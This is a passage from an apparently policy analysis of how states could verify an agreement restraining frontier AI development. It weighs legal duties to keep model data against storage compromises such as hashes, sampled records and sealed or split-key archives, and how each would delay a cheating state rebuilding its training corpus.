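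### Legal duties to keep data

Courts and regulators can also require companies to keep data. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. News organisations suing the company for copyright infringement wanted the logs as evidence. The duty to keep new output ended that September. If a restraint agreement had required companies to destroy frontier models' outputs, the order would have required OpenAI to keep some of the same material.

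European law is less of an obstacle. According to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), the EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Neither rule requires them to keep the model itself in working order.

Arms control also offers a precedent for making states share technical records. Scher and colleagues note that under START I, the parties exchanged almost all the measurements their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play them back. A treaty could similarly require each side to keep its training records available. Storage would add little cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text a model processes for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

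### Compromises between keeping and deleting

Baker and colleagues list several ways to store less data, or store it more safely, without giving up verification. They want to protect private and secret information, not to slow down rebuilding. The idea of using these measures to limit rebuilding is an inference, as are the delays in the table. The delays are based on the earlier example, in which a new corpus takes six months to assemble, and assume that nobody has a hidden copy.

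| What remains | What inspectors could still check | Delay compared with keeping everything | Status of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash per dataset | Whether a file found later is the declared dataset | Up to 6 months | Inference from published methods |
| One hash per document | Also the starting weights, the data order and whether an exact document was included | Possibly much less than 6 months | Inference from published methods |
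| A 1% sample chosen by the verifier | The sampled parts of the run | Somewhat less than 6 months | Published, for privacy |
| A sealed archive in the owner's country | Everything | About 1.5 days | Published, for privacy |
| A sealed archive with a divided key | Everything, if the key holders cooperate | Up to 6 months | Inference |
| Everything until an audit ends, then one hash per dataset | Everything at first, then only whether a file matches | None at first, then up to 6 months | Short storage published, for privacy |

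A list containing only a hash of each document could still help a state rebuild its corpus. The state could hash every page in Common Crawl and keep those whose hashes are on the list, which would reproduce the old filter's choices without the filter. It would have to extract the text in exactly the same way as before, which is possible if it still has the software. For Dolma 3's web text, the list would take up only about 100 gigabytes.

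The hashes in *Training Witnesses* could reveal even more. To make the data searchable, the program calculates a simple hash for every window of *L* consecutive tokens, then moves the window along by one token. By the published formula, two neighbouring hashes are related by

next hash − *a* × this hash = token entering − *a*^*L* × token leaving

where *a* is a fixed number and all the arithmetic gives remainders after division by a large prime. Only two tokens are unknown, and with a vocabulary of about 100,000 a computer can find them by trial. If the certificate lists these hashes in order, and the fixed numbers are public so that verifiers can search it, anyone could turn the certificate back into the text. This is an inference from the formula, and a better choice of hash could prevent it. A single hash for the whole dataset reveals nothing useful, but it only lets inspectors recognise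 the dataset if they find it.

**A small sample.** Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick random items from a list of hashes, without seeing the data, and that the prover keep only those items. For a training run, each item would have to be a whole stretch of the run, with the checkpoints from its start and end. A 1% sample of a 15-trillion-token corpus contains 150 billion tokens, far too few to pretrain a frontier model. But that is plenty to train a new filter, so a state that kept the sample would save part of the work of rebuilding. The checkpoints could be more valuable than the text, so the sample would have to exclude late stretches of any run whose model the agreement bans.

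The published version of joint custody is encrypted storage in a secure building in the data owner's own country. If that country's government could obtain the key, it could break in and copy both drives in about 33 hours. Inspectors would notice, so there would at least be a warning.

Dividing the key to an archive among several parties would make a break-in useless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews proposals to divide control over the start of a training run in the same way. But if the United States and China each held half of the key, a country that cheated would withhold its half, and the other could not open its own archive. A neutral body could hold a third share, with any two shares enough to open an archive. How soon the honest country got its data back would then depend on the neutral body, so both governments would have to trust it to decide within days.

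Baker and colleagues suggest that stored data might be deleted after only a few days if the checks find no discrepancies. Shavit's inspectors would probably need at least a month. After deletion, nobody could re-examine the run with better methods. Cankaya relies on such later checks to deter cheating, because a prover who expects them has to fool tests that don't exist yet.

That loss matters most for new runs, where the verifier is trying to deter future violations. For the old frontier runs, inspectors mainly need the records once, to check the inventory before the company destroys the data. But if that audit took a year, a state that withdrew before it ended would still have all the data.
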